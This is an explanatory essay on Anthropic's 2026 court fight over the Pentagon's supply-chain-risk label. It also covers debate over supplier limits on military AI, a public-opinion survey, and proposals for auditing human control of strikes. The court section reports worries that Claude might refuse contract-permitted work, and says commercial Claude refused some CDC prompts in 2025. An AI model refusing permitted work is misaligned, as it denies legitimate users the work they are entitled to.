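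The Pentagon formalized the label in early March under two separate laws. Even then, Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified it, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on the contract wording.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the label while it hears the case |
| 27 August | Judge Rita Lin in California strikes down the label under one law as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism |
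| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the label under the other law, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing, including by the full D.C. Circuit |
| 18 November | The government asks the full court to refuse |

Both rulings stand, but the September one allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar contractors from using it in defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. The request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. That day, Michael said on television that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities".

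### Should a supplier set limits?

The government's main argument is that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Unlike a president, Anthropic's chief executive can't be voted out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier providing essential software while keeping control over its lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure the software will work when they need it.

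As an example of what he feared, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Nobody would want an officer to have to make that call with missiles on the way, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage policy.

Amodei agrees that the military should make operational decisions. His two exceptions, he says, "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He argues that Claude isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which partly addresses the worry about dependence.

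The two courts looked at different ways a supplier might interfere. Lin found that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't alter a model or shut it down once it is installed on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic's usage policy is a contract term that the company has no technical means of enforcing. The D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned with how Anthropic designs its models. It noted that the company trains Claude not to do certain things and said the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse work the contract allowed.

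Both courts are partly right. Anthropic can't switch Claude off during a battle, but it could deliver a new version that refuses more requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, though nothing suggests Anthropic intended this. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch common refusals but might miss rare ones.

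Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a reason to test every model thoroughly, but not to replace Claude with a competitor's model, since the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black box.

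In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic argues more broadly in its petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. If that reading stands, other suppliers will probably hesitate to restrict how their systems are used.

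Companies are a poor substitute for legislators, because they answer to their owners and can change their policies quickly. But an "all lawful uses" standard restrains a military only as far as the law does, and no treaty on the conduct of war explicitly requires a human in the loop. Until legislators require one, the only explicit rule may be in a supplier's contract.

Even Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would have changed little about ordinary targeting, because it probably wouldn't apply to a strike that an officer had approved, however quickly.

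### Google and Microsoft

When Google gave up its Maven contract in 2018, it also promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Google left the programme altogether, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep working for the Pentagon with two exceptions. Neither company's decision stopped the military. Other companies took over Google's work, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

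A refusal would have more effect if several leading companies made it together. Some of their employees support that, though they don't decide what their companies sell. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

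In September 2025 Microsoft cut off Israel's Unit 8200 from some storage and AI services. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Before cutting off access, the company investigated and found evidence for parts of the report.

Microsoft could limit the unit's use because the unit was using computers that Microsoft runs. Anthropic has no such control over a model on the Pentagon's own network. Even Microsoft acted only after journalists told it what to look for. A customer that loses one cloud provider can also move its data to another.

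### What the public will accept

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people about military AI, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online in January 2026, shortly before the war with Iran. Participants rated six uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate".

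| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Recommending evacuation routes | Drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying potential targets for air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention |

Support was higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as the machine did more by itself. The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular in every country. People who expected AI to benefit society were the most likely to support its military use, followed by people with hawkish views on foreign policy. Moral opposition to machines that make life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous lethal system. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more risks in AI were also more supportive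 of its military use, perhaps because they think going without it would be too risky for their country.

Jungherr and colleagues call public opinion "conditionally permissive". But their survey can't isolate the effect of human control, because its scenarios differ in more than lethality and automation. For example, one is about evacuation and another about satellite images. The scenario about air strikes also doesn't mention how often the software is wrong or how long anyone spends checking its suggestions. People might answer differently if they heard that a third of the names on a target list belonged to civilians.

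Politicians therefore face the most resistance to fully autonomous killing, which most of their promises already address. They face less resistance to software that recommends targets, even though it is already widely used. The survey doesn't measure whether these views affect how people vote.

### What an outside auditor would need

To check a government's claim of human control, an outside body would need records from before, during and after a strike. An inspector general, a parliamentary committee with security-cleared staff or a special court could check the claim if the law gave it access to those records.

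| Record | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Every recommendation, including those that people refused | Whether reviewers ever say no, and whether they were right to |
| The time of each click and the sources the reviewer opened | Whether the reviewer saw the evidence or only a summary |
| The date of every image, intercept and database entry | Whether the case relied on old intelligence |
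| The software version, its settings and any question typed into it | Whether the same software makes the same recommendation again |
| Damage assessments, footage and evidence from the ground | Whether the target was what the record said |

The version of a model like Claude is easy to record. According to Lin's order, an installed Claude model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic has to replace it to update it. An auditor could ask the old model the same question again, and should do so several times because a language model's answers can vary.

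Auditors could check a random sample of strikes instead of all of them. Suppose they picked 300 of the roughly 11,000 strikes on Iran up to the end of March and found that a reviewer had opened the underlying evidence in all 300. They could then be about 95 per cent confident that reviewers had skipped this step in fewer than 1 per cent of strikes. But a random sample could easily miss one terrible mistake, so auditors should also examine every strike with a credible report of civilian deaths.

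Auditors would need to know that nobody had edited the logs afterwards. Each evening the military could send them a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the day's log. The code reveals nothing useful about the log's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes even one character. This wouldn't show that the log was complete or accurate to begin with, so auditors also need satellite images and witnesses from outside the military.

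Access also needs a deadline that doesn't depend on the military's own inquiry. A law could require staff to hand over the records within, say, 60 days of a credible report of civilian deaths.

### Would disclosure help the enemy?

Disclosing some of this information would help an adversary. If an armed group learned that the software scores people for changing phones, its members could keep the same phones. If an army learned that a model often fails to recognise striped lorries, it could paint stripes on its lorries. Intercepts in a target folder might also reveal whose phone was tapped.

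But an auditor can read these records without publishing them. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, already plays a similar role for surveillance, with access to secret warrants and an annual public report that describes serious surveillance errors. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office has staff with security clearances who audit classified programmes.

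The public could get totals after a delay, such as the number of recommendations, the share that reviewers rejected and the number of confirmed wrong strikes. One annual figure for a whole force would give an enemy little help in hiding a particular launcher. In a campaign with only a few strikes, even totals might give something away, so the auditor could hold them back for longer.

Governments could often say more about past strikes. Iran knows where the missiles landed in Minab and what the building was. Learning the date of the American record that still listed the school as a military site would give it little military advantage. Learning how an American agency had intercepted a commander's calls might help it a great deal, so an auditor could publish the date and keep the intercept secret.
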